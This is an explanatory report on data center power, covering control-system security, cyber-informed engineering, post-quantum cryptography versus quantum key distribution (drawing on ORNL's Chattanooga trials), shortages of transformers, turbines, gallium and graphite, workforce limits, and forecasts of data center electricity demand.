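Even a secure server will overheat if its cooling pump stops. Small computers called controllers send commands to pumps, fans, breakers and backup power units. Some common protocols for those commands, such as Modbus, have no built-in way to check who sent them. Operators also connect this equipment to networks to monitor it. Those networks often extend to office computers, mobile devices and outside cloud services, according to ITPro's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Data Center Power and Cooling Infrastructure Systems*.

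Disconnecting the controls from all outside networks would remove many of these routes, but a flexible data center has to receive requests from the grid operator. The institute's plans for flexible loads therefore make secure communications more important.

At a very large site, a control fault can also affect the grid. The backup systems that caused the sudden losses of load in Virginia were following their settings, with no intruder involved. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026) describes another accidental case, in which the voltage on Dominion's network oscillated about 15 times a second for nearly two hours. Dominion traced the oscillation to backup power units at data centers. It seemed to die down after a change to the settings of a STATCOM, a device that steadies voltage.

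Utilities usually see only a site's total power use, not its backup settings or the state of its batteries. Idaho National Laboratory recommends "digital assurance", which means checking in advance and in real time that a large load will behave as expected. The lab draws this lesson from Texas, where about 1,700 MW of solar generation shut down after a routine fault in 2022, largely because of default protection settings. Engineers had models of such plants but had not always checked that the installed settings matched them. Each software update at a data center could create a similar mismatch.

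In May 2026 the grid reliability body NERC issued *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads*, voluntary guidance that covers physical security, cybersecurity and grid operation. According to IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026), its advice includes separating networks, authenticating messages, restricting remote access, checking suppliers and planning jointly for incidents.

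IFP, a think tank, expects no enforceable duties for data centers before 2028. It wanted federal regulators to offer faster grid connections to flexible sites that meet security requirements, but FERC's June orders covered five subjects and security was not among them. IFP argues that the matter is urgent because AI now finds software flaws quickly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks of testing. Software companies can use such models to fix their products, but data center operators would be unwise to rely on their software being free of flaws.

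### Cyber-informed engineering

In cyber-informed engineering, engineers assume that digital controls may fail or that an intruder may take them over. They identify the worst physical result that could follow, then change the design to prevent it or make it less harmful. Idaho National Laboratory began the foundational work in 2015, and DOE released a national strategy in 2022.

The method's main tool is the engineered control. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, engineered controls act on the physical process or the algorithms that run it, whereas ordinary cybersecurity protects the digital layer. For example, a password makes an intruder less likely to reach a valve, while a metal stop that keeps the valve from closing fully limits the harm if the intruder does reach it.

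Idaho National Laboratory (2024) sets out twelve principles, including engineered controls. "Design simplification" means leaving out digital functions a machine does not need. "Digital asset awareness" means knowing which equipment contains software. "Planned resilience" means preparing to keep running, perhaps at reduced output, when part of the system fails. Other principles cover suppliers, access to engineering drawings and staff habits.

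#### A cooling plant that can survive bad software

Suppose a data hall has computers that draw 10 MW. Cooling water enters at 25 °C and must leave below 45 °C. The water circuit, including a storage tank, holds 200 metric tons. Software controls the pumps and the cooling tower fans, so its engineers consider what would happen if the software stopped the pumps or the fans.

To guard against a pump failure, they install one constant-speed pump with a manual switch and no network connection. The software controls only the extra pumps. If the constant pump moves 160 kilograms of water a second, the water warms by

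$$\Delta T = \frac{10{,}000}{160 \times 4.18} \approx 15\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

and leaves at 40 °C. The software can add to this flow but cannot reduce it.

If the fans stopped and the towers removed no heat at all, the water would warm at

$$\frac{10{,}000}{200{,}000 \times 4.18} \approx 0.012\ ^\circ\text{C per second}$$

or about 0.7 °C a minute. It would use up the remaining 5 °C margin in seven minutes. A mechanical thermostat, wired straight to the fan motors, could start them when the incoming water reached 27 °C, after slightly less than three minutes. If the thermostat failed too, a technician would have about four minutes to bypass the software and start the fans by hand. A tank twice as large would roughly double those times.

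As a last resort, a temperature switch could protect a hall by cutting power to its computers. But if the same bad software overheated all the halls on a campus with 50 of them, 50 identical switches could take 500 MW off the grid almost at once. The engineers should therefore make the halls shut down in stages.

The constant-speed pump also wastes electricity. At half load, a flow of 80 kilograms a second would be enough, and a variable-speed pump could supply it with about an eighth of the power. A permanent minimum flow would rule out some of the energy savings that researchers have predicted for Frontier's cooling plant. Physical safeguards also need regular testing, because a thermostat can stick.

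None of these measures protects data, so Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents the method as a supplement to cybersecurity standards. The guide gives engineers questions to ask at each stage of a project, not a fixed procedure. Engineers can therefore use the method in very different kinds of plants, but outsiders can't easily check whether a data center has followed it.

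### Two ways to make communications quantum-safe

A physical limit can make a false command less harmful, but it cannot show whether a request to cut power came from the grid operator. Cryptographic authentication shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. For control commands, this usually matters more than encryption, which hides the message.

Many systems rely on public-key cryptography, in which a sender signs a message with a private key and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. RSA, a widely used form, is secure because the prime factors of a very large number are hard to find. A powerful enough quantum computer could find them quickly. An intruder could record encrypted files today and read them once such a machine exists. The intruder would have to wait until then to forge commands, but today's power equipment may still be in service.

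Post-quantum cryptography replaces factoring with mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. It runs on ordinary computers and networks, so operators can often install it as a software update. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. The main risk is that somebody finds a fast way to solve the new problems, which would force operators to replace their encryption again.

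Quantum key distribution (QKD) uses light to give two parties the same secret random number, or key. In the best-known version, the sender transmits very faint pulses, ideally single photons, or particles of light. Each photon carries one random bit in its polarization, the direction in which its electric field vibrates. For each one, the sender randomly chooses an upright or a diagonal pair of directions, and the receiver guesses which pair to measure. Afterward, they compare their choices over an ordinary connection and keep only the bits where they matched, which is about half.

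An eavesdropper who measures every photon also has to guess. Half of the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess gives the receiver a random bit, which is incorrect half the time. About a quarter of the bits they keep would then disagree:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The two parties estimate the error rate and discard the key if the rate is too high. Otherwise they correct the errors and shorten the key to remove anything an eavesdropper might have learned. The light carries only the key, and the messages travel over an ordinary network.

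### ORNL's quantum keys in Chattanooga

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) has tested quantum key distribution (QKD) with Los Alamos National Laboratory and EPB, Chattanooga's electricity and telecommunications utility. ORNL's *ORNL teams with Los Alamos, EPB to demonstrate next-generation grid security tech* describes their first demonstration, which linked two different QKD systems.

In March 2020 they went on to connect an operations center and three substations, using fibers separate from those that run the grid. Evans, Alshowkan and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Node QKD at an Electrical Utility*, report the results:

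| Link | Length | Secret key produced |
|---|---|---|
| Operations center to substation A | 3.4 km | About 128 bits a second |
| Substation A to substation B | 10.2 km | 1,310 bits a second |
| Substation B to substation C | 8.3 km | 1,892 bits a second |
| Whole network | 21.9 km | 115 bits a second |

The shortest link was the slowest because each link used a different QKD system, and it limited the whole network to 115 bits of key a second. At that rate, the network could deliver a new 256-bit key about every two seconds, which is plenty for authenticating commands. But the one-time pad, the most secure form of encryption, uses up one bit of key for every bit of message, so a 256-byte message would need about 18 seconds' worth of key.

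The substations served as relays. Each one decrypted the key it received and re-encrypted it for the next link, so anyone who controlled a relay could read the key. Evans and colleagues explain that such a relay needs fences, cameras and trusted staff, although Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, LANL-developed quantum technologies go the distance* (2020) called it "virtually invulnerable to cyberattacks".

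During the 28-hour trial, badly timed software updates cut the ordinary network connection twice, for about five and a half hours in total. Wind shook the overhead cables, which raised the error rate on the middle link and slowed its key production. ORNL has since developed a way to continuously correct the effects of wind and temperature on polarization. The method ran for more than 30 hours without interruption on EPB's commercial quantum network, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL partnership with EPB tests new method for protecting quantum networks*. That test sent linked pairs of photons, rather than keys, between sites only about half a mile apart.

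#### Authenticating commands

Alshowkan, Evans and colleagues used the keys to protect messages between simulated energy equipment at two EPB sites 3.4 km apart (*Authentication of Smart Grid Communications using Quantum Key Distribution*, 2021). The sender combined each message with a secret key to calculate a short code. The receiver repeated the calculation and rejected the message if the codes differed. A time stamp prevented an intruder from reusing a valid command recorded earlier.

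Creating and checking a code took less than 2 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. An RSA signature took about 30 milliseconds with a 2,048-bit key, a size the researchers describe as currently recommended. With a 4,096-bit key, it took about 160 milliseconds, long enough to risk synchronization errors on the grid.

The comparison shows the advantage of shared keys rather than of quantum technology, because the same code would be just as fast if a technician had installed the key by hand. The code also relies on AES, a conventional cipher, so its security still depends partly on mathematics.

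### Why the NSA prefers post-quantum cryptography

The US National Security Agency (NSA) does not recommend QKD for national security systems unless the technology overcomes five limitations, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* lists. ORNL's trials illustrate most of them:

| NSA's objection | Evidence from the Chattanooga trials |
|---|---|
| QKD cannot confirm who is sending the light | All three systems in the 2020 trial needed a key shared in advance |
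| It needs special equipment and dedicated connections | The 22 km route used about 88 km of fiber |
| Relays add cost and the risk of a disloyal insider | Relays handled keys in readable form |
| Hardware flaws can undermine the theoretical security | The trials measured performance, not resistance to attack |
| Its sensitivity makes it easier to disrupt | Wind alone reduced the supply of keys |

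In 2020, ORNL's Nicholas Peters argued that quantum key distribution (QKD) could, in principle, stay secure for the decades that the grid equipment it protects is in use. Raymond Newell of Los Alamos said its guarantees "do not rely on assumptions". The NSA argues that QKD's actual security depends on how well engineers build the equipment, and researchers have broken into commercial systems through hardware weaknesses. The NSA considers post-quantum cryptography cheaper and easier to maintain than QKD.

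Its advice does not bind commercial data centers, but most of its reasons apply to them too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view and will not support QKD for government or military use, according to its *Quantum security technologies*.

QKD makes most sense on a short link between a data center and its substation, where distance is no obstacle. Even there, a technician could instead deliver the key on a memory card. A card can hold a gigabyte of key, which the Chattanooga network, at 115 bits a second, would take more than two years to produce. The card could be stolen or copied on the way, a risk that QKD avoids, but a utility may find it easier to guard a technician than to maintain a quantum network. Post-quantum cryptography is the better default, and QKD could add a second layer on a few important links.

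### What the institute has published on security

ORNL describes the institute's security plans in only two sentences on the institute's page and one in the launch announcement. It doesn't specify in either place whether "quantum-safe" means post-quantum cryptography, quantum key distribution (QKD) or both.

At the February workshop, Mason Rice of ORNL moderated the security panel, which was to discuss "potential security scenarios" and the risks of fast-growing demand. ORNL has released no findings from the panel or from the breakout group on security. The planned workshop report would be the obvious place for them.

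The laboratory has security expertise outside the institute. Its specialists look for weaknesses in grid components and supply chains. According to McDowell, its supercomputing center completed a new network intrusion detection system in April 2025 because the old one could not handle the growing volume of data. Idaho National Laboratory has gone further with data centers. Its *TA for Large Loads Integration* (2026) describes technical assistance for developers and utilities that draws on cyber-informed engineering, and its *Power for Data Centers* lists the help as free.

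ORNL has good reason to keep the weaknesses of its own computers secret. It could still apply Idaho's questions to the cooling plant for Frontier or Lux, then publish the resulting general design rules and how much electricity and equipment they require.

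## Materials, components and skilled workers

A data center with good converters and safe controls can still stand idle while it waits for a transformer. A large transformer ordered in the United States now takes more than two years to deliver, and GE Vernova is taking gas turbine reservations for 2031. China dominates the supply of gallium for power chips and graphite for batteries. ORNL has worked on magnets, recycling and 3D printing for years, but the worst shortages are of factories and trained workers, and a laboratory can do little to relieve those quickly.

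| Item | Current wait | Dependence on other countries | Narrowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | More than two years, and up to four for some | Imports supply about 80% | Electrical steel and factory space |
| Gas turbines | Three to five years for many models | Makers are American, German, Japanese and Italian | Casting the hottest parts |
| Power chips made with gallium | Depends on Chinese export licenses | China produces 99% of new gallium | Refining the metal |
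| Grid batteries | Usually shorter than for turbines | China makes most cells and over 90% of battery-grade graphite | Purifying and shaping graphite |

### Transformers

The magnetic field in a transformer's core constantly changes direction, and grain-oriented electrical steel wastes much less energy with each change than ordinary steel would. It contains about 3% silicon, and mills roll and heat it until its crystals line up. The only American producer is Cleveland-Cliffs' Butler Works in Pennsylvania, according to McCormick (2026) in *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential*. A long breakdown there would leave American transformer makers dependent on imported steel. Glover (2026) reported in *Feds, Cleveland-Cliffs tout $200M investment in Butler Works* that the mill is getting a $200 million investment, including $75 million in federal money.

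A transformer factory stacks thin sheets of this steel into a core, winds copper coils around it, dries the insulation, fills the tank with oil and tests the unit at high voltage. Most large units are custom designs, so factories cannot build them in advance. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that typical waits have grown in four years from about six months to more than two years. *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (Reuters Events, 2026) reports that waits for some high-capacity units reach four years.

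Imports were expected to supply about 80% of power transformers and 50% of the smaller distribution transformers in 2025, according to Energy Central's *Grid transformers face significant supply deficits, says Wood Mackenzie*. American makers' imports of finished cores also rose, from $10 million a month in 2018 to more than $40 million a month in 2025, as companies tried to protect themselves from changing tariffs, according to EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*. A tariff on foreign steel can therefore push core-making abroad and reduce demand for Butler's steel.

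#### Will copper run out first?

*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) predicts that copper will be the first material to limit production of grid equipment, starting in 2027. Yao and Dvorkin estimated how much new and replacement equipment the country will need, calculated how many tons of metal that would take, and compared the result with the likely supply. If electricity demand grows quickly, they expect the country to be short of 270 to 274 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of equipment by 2030, about 28.5% of what it needs. One GVA is roughly enough capacity to carry a gigawatt.

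That total includes solar inverters, battery converters and backup power supplies. Tuddenham reported that the shortfall for transformers alone would be almost 15%, or about 25% if trade with unstable partners collapsed. If demand grew only modestly, there would be enough transformers.

Data center transformers need about 280 tons of copper per GVA, four times as much as ordinary ones, so a 100 MW site needs roughly 28 tons. Manufacturers rarely disclose their capacity, so Yao and Dvorkin used the supply of materials as a substitute, estimating it partly from how industries use metals today. Transformer makers could outbid some of those industries, which makes the copper forecast less alarming than it seems. Even if all the missing equipment were data center transformers, it would need only about 77,000 tons of copper, roughly 5% of annual US use. Electrical steel is harder to replace because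 other American mills do not make it.

Some brokers deny there is a real shortage and blame buyers for looking too narrowly, POWER reported. Brokers have an interest in selling what they can find, but their argument is plausible for smaller units. Utilities use almost 40,000 different configurations of distribution transformer, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative*. A utility that accepted more configurations could buy from more suppliers or borrow a spare from a neighboring utility. That flexibility helps much less with a custom transformer weighing hundreds of tons.

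New factories will help, but not soon. Hitachi Energy plans to start production in 2029 at a $528 million plant in Mississippi (Kowalski, 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). Siemens Energy intends to expand its transformer capacity 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

### Gas turbines

Developers who want their own power plants also face long waits for gas turbines. GE Vernova's turbine backlog reached 116 GW at the end of June, up from 100 GW three months earlier, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). In 2025, the company counted reserved factory slots as well as signed orders in its order pipeline, according to Utility Dive. If the new figure also includes reservations, some of those turbines may never be built. Siemens Energy has a backlog of nearly 70 GW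 and typical waits of three years or more, Penrod reported.

The hardest parts of a gas turbine to make are the blades in its hottest section, where the gas is hotter than the metal's melting point. Foundries cast the most demanding blades as single crystals of nickel alloy, with fine channels inside for cooling air. Few companies can do this, and makers of aircraft engines compete for the same castings, so a turbine manufacturer can add an assembly line and still lack blades.

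*Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that the main gas turbine suppliers are expanding and that Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market. GE Vernova's orders remained strong but slowed in the autumn, according to *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* (Industrial Info Resources). The share made abroad matters less for turbines than for transformers because the three largest turbine makers all have factories in the United States.

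The transformer shortage also affects private power plants, which usually need a step-up transformer to raise the generator's voltage. The research firm Wood Mackenzie found that the average wait for these transformers was 144 weeks in 2025, according to a Chinese news report, 赵's *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*.

### Gallium for power chips

Gallium is a soft metal that refiners extract as a by-product, mostly when they turn bauxite into alumina to make aluminum. Bauxite contains only about 50 parts per million of gallium, so a ton of the metal requires at least 20,000 tons of ore, and opening a mine for gallium alone makes no sense. China produces 99% of the world's new supply because its alumina refineries installed gallium extraction equipment with government support and drove competitors out of the market.

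Gallium is in severe shortage outside China. Hart and Funaiole report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that the price reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than triple the price at the start of 2025. China's exports of the raw metal fell by 94% in 2025. American buyers turned to Germany, Japan, Taiwan and others, which recycle scrap from chip factories. The gallium in that scrap originally came largely from China, so recycling makes the existing supply last longer but still depends on Chinese gallium.

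Power chips need very little gallium. The gallium nitride layer on a silicon wafer is only about 5 micrometers thick. On a wafer 20 cm across, it contains about 0.8 grams of gallium, worth $1.50 at the record price. Even if manufacturing wasted nine-tenths of the gallium, one ton would be enough for about 125,000 wafers. Chipmakers can therefore afford the high price, but they cannot make these chips without gallium. Storing several years' supply would be easy, since a ton takes up about as much space as a bathtub. Buying it would be harder, and Hart and Funaiole warn that large government purchases for a stockpile could make the shortage worse.

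ORNL's 7 kW converter uses gallium nitride, while the 10,000-volt devices in its medium-voltage converter use silicon carbide, which contains no gallium. A gallium shortage would therefore affect small, fast converters close to the servers more than equipment at the grid connection.

### Graphite for grid batteries

When a lithium-ion battery charges, lithium moves into its graphite electrode, the anode. A grid battery needs roughly a kilogram of graphite per kilowatt-hour of storage, so one that could supply a 100 MW data center for four hours would contain about 400 tons. At that scale, a company could not keep a few years' supply of graphite in a storeroom.

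Several countries mine graphite, and factories can also make it by heating petroleum coke to nearly 3,000 °C. China's control is strongest at the next stage, where plants purify the graphite, shape it into tiny particles and coat them. A new North American mine would still have to send its graphite to China unless someone also built a processing plant.

Batteries are easier to obtain than turbines for now. The Invading Sea reports that utilities facing turbine delays have turned to battery storage, among other options. The greater risk with batteries is a sudden loss of supply if trade relations worsen.

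### China's export controls in December 2026

China has paused its strictest controls but still requires licenses. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and first suspended the ban in November 2025. The Ministry of Commerce has extended the suspension until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The same suspension applies to stricter checks on who buys graphite and why. A separate ban on sales to the American military remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

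| Chinese control | Status | Current end of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and graphite exports | In force | – |
| General ban on gallium exports to the United States | Suspended | January 27, 2027 |
| Stricter checks on graphite for the United States | Suspended | January 27, 2027 |
| Controls on lithium battery technology and materials, announced in October 2025 | Suspended | January 10, 2027 |
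| Ban on sales of dual-use goods to the American military | In force | – |

Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. The January 10 date comes from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

The licenses have mattered more than the suspended ban. The White House said in November 2025 that China would issue general licenses for gallium and graphite, according to Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls certain critical minerals related items*. But China approved its first gallium shipment to the United States since 2023 only in November 2026, around the time Trump met Xi Jinping. The shipment was less than one metric ton, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026).

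That could still be enough for many gallium nitride wafers, if it went to a company that makes them. But one shipment is weak evidence of a lasting change. China's gallium exports to other countries have swung from more than 15 tons in October 2025 to 3 kilograms in April 2026. The suspension ends in January, so someone planning a data center for 2028 cannot rely on it.

### The workshop's supply panel

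Edgar Lara-Curzio moderated a panel on these problems on the first afternoon of ORNL's workshop. Indium Corporation, which sells gallium and other specialty metals, discussed recovering trace metals and expanding mining and refining in North America. Recovery depends partly on refining capacity, since many trace metals come from refineries that mainly produce something else. If an alumina or zinc refinery closes, the country also loses a possible source of gallium. To supply gallium, a working refinery needs extra equipment to capture it and a buyer willing to pay for it even when Chinese gallium is cheap.

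Government support could bridge that gap. The Pentagon and other agencies have invested in new gallium plants at home and abroad, but Hart and Funaiole do not expect them to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, warned that new designs can create new bottlenecks. Solid-state transformers, for example, use far less electrical steel but many more semiconductor switches. A buyer who chose one to avoid a two-year wait could instead face a shortage of switches.

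The change to 800 volts DC involves a similar tradeoff. It saves copper inside the rack but requires DC breakers and connectors that few factories make in large numbers. ORNL therefore has good reason to consider the supply of parts early, before it spends years perfecting a converter that manufacturers can't build in quantity.

### Technicians and specialists

The workshop also covered the shortage of technicians and power electronics specialists. The two jobs require different training: technicians install cables, connect cooling loops and repair equipment on site, while specialists design the converters and work out why several on the same line have become unstable.

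Transformer factories need skilled workers too, because people still wind many large coils by hand and a small mistake can ruin the unit in its final test. Training an experienced winder takes longer than ordering a winding machine. Utility Dive reported that GE Vernova had added hundreds of factory workers by October 2025.

An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, and a doctorate in power electronics takes about as long. Someone who starts either in 2027 will finish after Hitachi's Mississippi factory is due to open. The fastest remedy is shorter courses, which can prepare experienced electricians for 800-volt DC or liquid cooling, but they also take those electricians away from other building sites.

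ORNL can help train the specialists. GRID-C gives students and young engineers access to high-voltage equipment that few universities own, and the laboratory has close ties with the University of Tennessee. But GRID-C has a small staff and could train dozens of people a year rather than thousands, so community colleges, unions and manufacturers will have to train most of the technicians. According to ORNL, the institute plans to include the workforce and manufacturing capacity in its models. Colleges could at least use these to see which skills a region will lack.

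### ORNL's materials research

ORNL gives no results, timetable or named projects for the institute's work on supply chains and materials. The laboratory has a long record in the field, but mostly from projects with other purposes.

In 2016, ORNL researchers 3D-printed permanent magnets from a mixture of nylon and a neodymium alloy. The magnets performed at least as well as molded ones of the same composition, and printing wasted less of the rare earth metal. Such magnets are useful in motors and generators but are not used in transformers.

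A later project bears more directly on the transformer shortage. Researchers at the laboratory printed small transformer cores from steel with extra silicon. The silicon raises the steel's electrical resistance, which reduces the currents that heat the core, but it also makes the steel brittle and hard to roll into sheets, a step that printing avoids. The cores were laboratory samples, and size is a serious obstacle to printing full-scale ones. An ordinary 100 MVA transformer contains about 100 tons of steel, by Yao and Dvorkin's figures. A printer that melted 100 cubic centimeters an hour, a good speed for a machine with one laser, would need about 15 years of nonstop work to produce that much.

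Additive manufacturing (3D printing) makes more sense for molds, tools and complicated small parts. It could shorten the wait for a replacement pump part or a foundry mold, even if it doesn't replace steel mills. ORNL develops such methods with companies at its Manufacturing Demonstration Facility, where it held the second day of its workshop.

The laboratory's recycling work has gone furthest toward commercial use. Its researchers dissolve scrap magnets in acid and pass the liquid along thin, porous fibers. A chemical in the pores picks up the rare earth metals and releases them into a second liquid on the other side, leaving the iron behind. Momentum Technologies, a Texas company, licensed the process. Data centers could provide some of the scrap, because their old hard drives contain rare earth magnets. But the process does not recover the copper and electrical steel in transformers or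 the graphite in batteries.

ORNL's Genesis Mission project on rare earth deposits may eventually help find new sources, but a mine usually takes many years to develop after a discovery.

The gallium nitride converter and the tests of boiling coolant are better examples of work aimed at data centers than the magnets, printed cores and recycling process, which came earlier and also served other industries. Bringing that earlier work under the institute could be worthwhile if it leads to new experiments with data center equipment, but the institute has not published any so far.

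### What a laboratory can change, and how soon

ORNL cannot build a second electrical steel mill. The investment at Butler is more than 260 times the largest Phase I award in the Genesis competition, and it expands an existing plant. Building factories is a job for companies that expect steady orders, perhaps with government loans or purchase guarantees.

A laboratory can help sooner by finding ways for existing transformers to carry more power. A transformer's safe load depends largely on the temperature of its insulation, so it can carry more power on a cold day than on a hot one. Dynamic rating uses sensors and software to calculate this limit continuously. Utilities could adopt it within a year or two, and ORNL already develops inexpensive grid sensors. Yao and Dvorkin found that it would provide only partial relief. It helps least on hot afternoons, when demand for power is often highest.

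Testing could help on a similar timescale. If GRID-C showed that converters from different makers were interchangeable, a data center could switch suppliers when one ran short. Standard transformer designs would bring the same benefit, although utilities would have to give up some of their own specifications.

New materials will take longer. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) describes research on alternatives to grain-oriented steel, as well as a sensor that checks the condition of transformer oil. A new steel has to work in a small core and then in a full-size transformer, and utilities then have to be convinced that it will last for decades. Steelmakers also have to learn to produce it cheaply. Even if the laboratory work succeeded in 2027, the new steel would probably not be used in large numbers of transformers until the 2030s, after the factories now under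 construction have opened.

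## Forecasting demand, comparing sites and dividing the cost

Factories and power plants take years to build, so companies have to estimate now how much electricity data centers will need around 2030. At the institute's launch, ORNL said the figure could reach 17% of US electricity. That is the top of a range starting at 9%, and two research groups' central estimates are about 12% and 13%. ORNL's site-selection tool, MEGA-DC, uses such forecasts, and households can end up paying for errors in them through their electricity bills.

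### The source of the 17%

ORNL credited its launch figures to EPRI, the power industry's research institute. EPRI released the underlying study on February 26, 2026, as Marshall (2026) reported in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) puts data centers' present share of US electricity at 4% to 5%, based on their estimated use of 177 to 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours.

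For 2030, EPRI started from data center projects that companies are building or planning, and varied how many of them would be operating by then:

| Scenario | Under construction | In advanced planning | In early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The range is equivalent to roughly 380 to 790 TWh. ORNL's phrase "as high as 17%" is accurate, but it leaves out the 9% low end and so makes the growth look more certain than EPRI does.

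Only days earlier, ORNL's *Next-Generation Data Center (NGDC) Power and Security Workshop* page had given a much lower estimate, that data centers could represent "nearly one-tenth" of US demand by 2030. That figure probably came from EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024), whose four scenarios ranged from 4.6% to 9.1%. The highest scenario assumed growth of 15% a year, with AI spreading quickly and efficiency improving little. EPRI's highest projection from May 2024 is about the same as its lowest today. EPRI attributes the change mainly to a surge in projects over the previous 18 months.

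National percentages also don't show how concentrated the industry is. Data centers already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity. *Powering Intelligence*, a brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues on the 2026 study, projects that this share will reach 39% to 57% by 2030. The FAQs give a range of 41% to 59%.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecasts demand from the computers that companies are expected to buy. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate how many machines of each type will be switched on, multiply by their average power, and then add the overhead for cooling and power equipment:

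$$E = \text{PUE} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times \sum_i N_i P_i$$

Here N is the number of machines of type i and P is their average power. The actual model uses different PUEs for different kinds of data center. It puts demand at 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, and 649 TWh for 2030, or 11.8%. The 2030 figure falls to 521 TWh (9.5%) if every uncertain assumption is set to lower demand, and rises to 843 TWh (15.3%) if every one is set to raise it.

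The team also changed one assumption at a time. Cutting expected AI chip shipments by 15% lowers the 2030 forecast by about 11%, and retiring the chips after four years instead of five lowers it by 9%. The biggest change comes from assumptions about the servers that answer users' requests. If they draw 30% of their rated power when idle instead of 20%, and are 30% busy instead of 20%, demand rises by 133 TWh, more than two-thirds of what all US data centers used in 2024. Operators know how much power their servers draw when idle and how busy they are, but rarely publish this data.

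The percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable because they are based on different totals. EPRI's high scenario, 790 TWh, is 17% of about 4,650 TWh. Berkeley's share uses a NERC forecast of about 5,500 TWh, which would require the rest of the economy to use 24% more electricity than in 2024. EPRI's 790 TWh would be about 14% of that total. EPRI also counts cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley excludes. Terawatt-hours and megawatts are safer than percentages for planning a power plant or power line.

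Smith and colleagues also cite a lower forecast of about 430 TWh, which the International Energy Agency published in early 2025 using a similar method. Berkeley had newer shipment data, so the gap shows how quickly these forecasts become outdated.

#### Checking the forecasts against actual use

Data center electricity use would have to grow 12% to 27% a year from its 2024 level of 192 TWh to match EPRI's scenarios, and 22.5% a year to match Berkeley's central estimate. Worldwide, it grew 17% in 2025, according to a think tank's estimate in Storrow (2026), *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*.

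No agency directly measures how much electricity American data centers use, but broader statistics allow a rough check. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects the commercial sector, which includes data centers, to use 3.7% more electricity in 2026, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). The sector uses roughly 1,450 TWh, so the increase would be about 54 TWh. Steady growth along Berkeley's path would add 53 TWh in the same year. The two figures are consistent only if data centers account for almost all of the sector's growth.

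EIA expects total US electricity use to rise by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. EPRI's scenarios imply growth of 2% to 3.6% a year, so growth so far looks closer to the low scenario. Large projects take years to reach full power, and growth could still speed up later in the decade. On present evidence, 17% is a sensible figure for stress-testing the grid but a poor basis for deciding how much to build.

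Past alarms about data centers' energy use are another reason for caution. In the early 2000s, Congress asked for a study out of concern that data centers might use a third of all US energy by 2030, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). Data centers' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, but it barely grew from 2010 to 2017 because servers became more efficient and large cloud facilities replaced small company server rooms. AI chips are also becoming more efficient, though so far companies have used the gains to run more AI.

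### Duplicate requests and missing data

A developer who needs one 500 MW site may ask three utilities for 500 MW each and build wherever power is available first. Each utility sees a serious customer, and a forecaster who adds up the three requests counts 1,500 MW. Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue* describes such duplicate requests as close to standard practice. The data center company Flexential often negotiates with several power providers at once to see which request will succeed first.

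Techstrong IT reported that developers have requested more than 1,066 GW of power across the country, and that the research firm Wood Mackenzie expects suppliers to provide only about 28% of it. That is about 300 GW, twice the 148 GW of grid connections that corresponds to Berkeley's central estimate for 2030. Many of the successful requests would therefore have to be for later years, or some of the 300 GW will never be used.

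Another error is to treat connection capacity as demand. Berkeley's 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW, and the 148 GW figure is based on data centers using an average of only half their connection capacity. Operators request more capacity than they need so that they have room for spare equipment, maintenance and growth.

Utilities can't easily remove the duplicates because there is no standard practice for vetting these projects, according to Fortune (2025). Brian Savoy, Duke Energy's finance chief, wants the industry to prevent "double, triple and quadruple counting", *‘Phantom’ data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs* reports. Some utilities also have an incentive to overestimate demand because regulators let them earn a return on what they build, as Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Center Power Play*, a study from the Union of Concerned Scientists.

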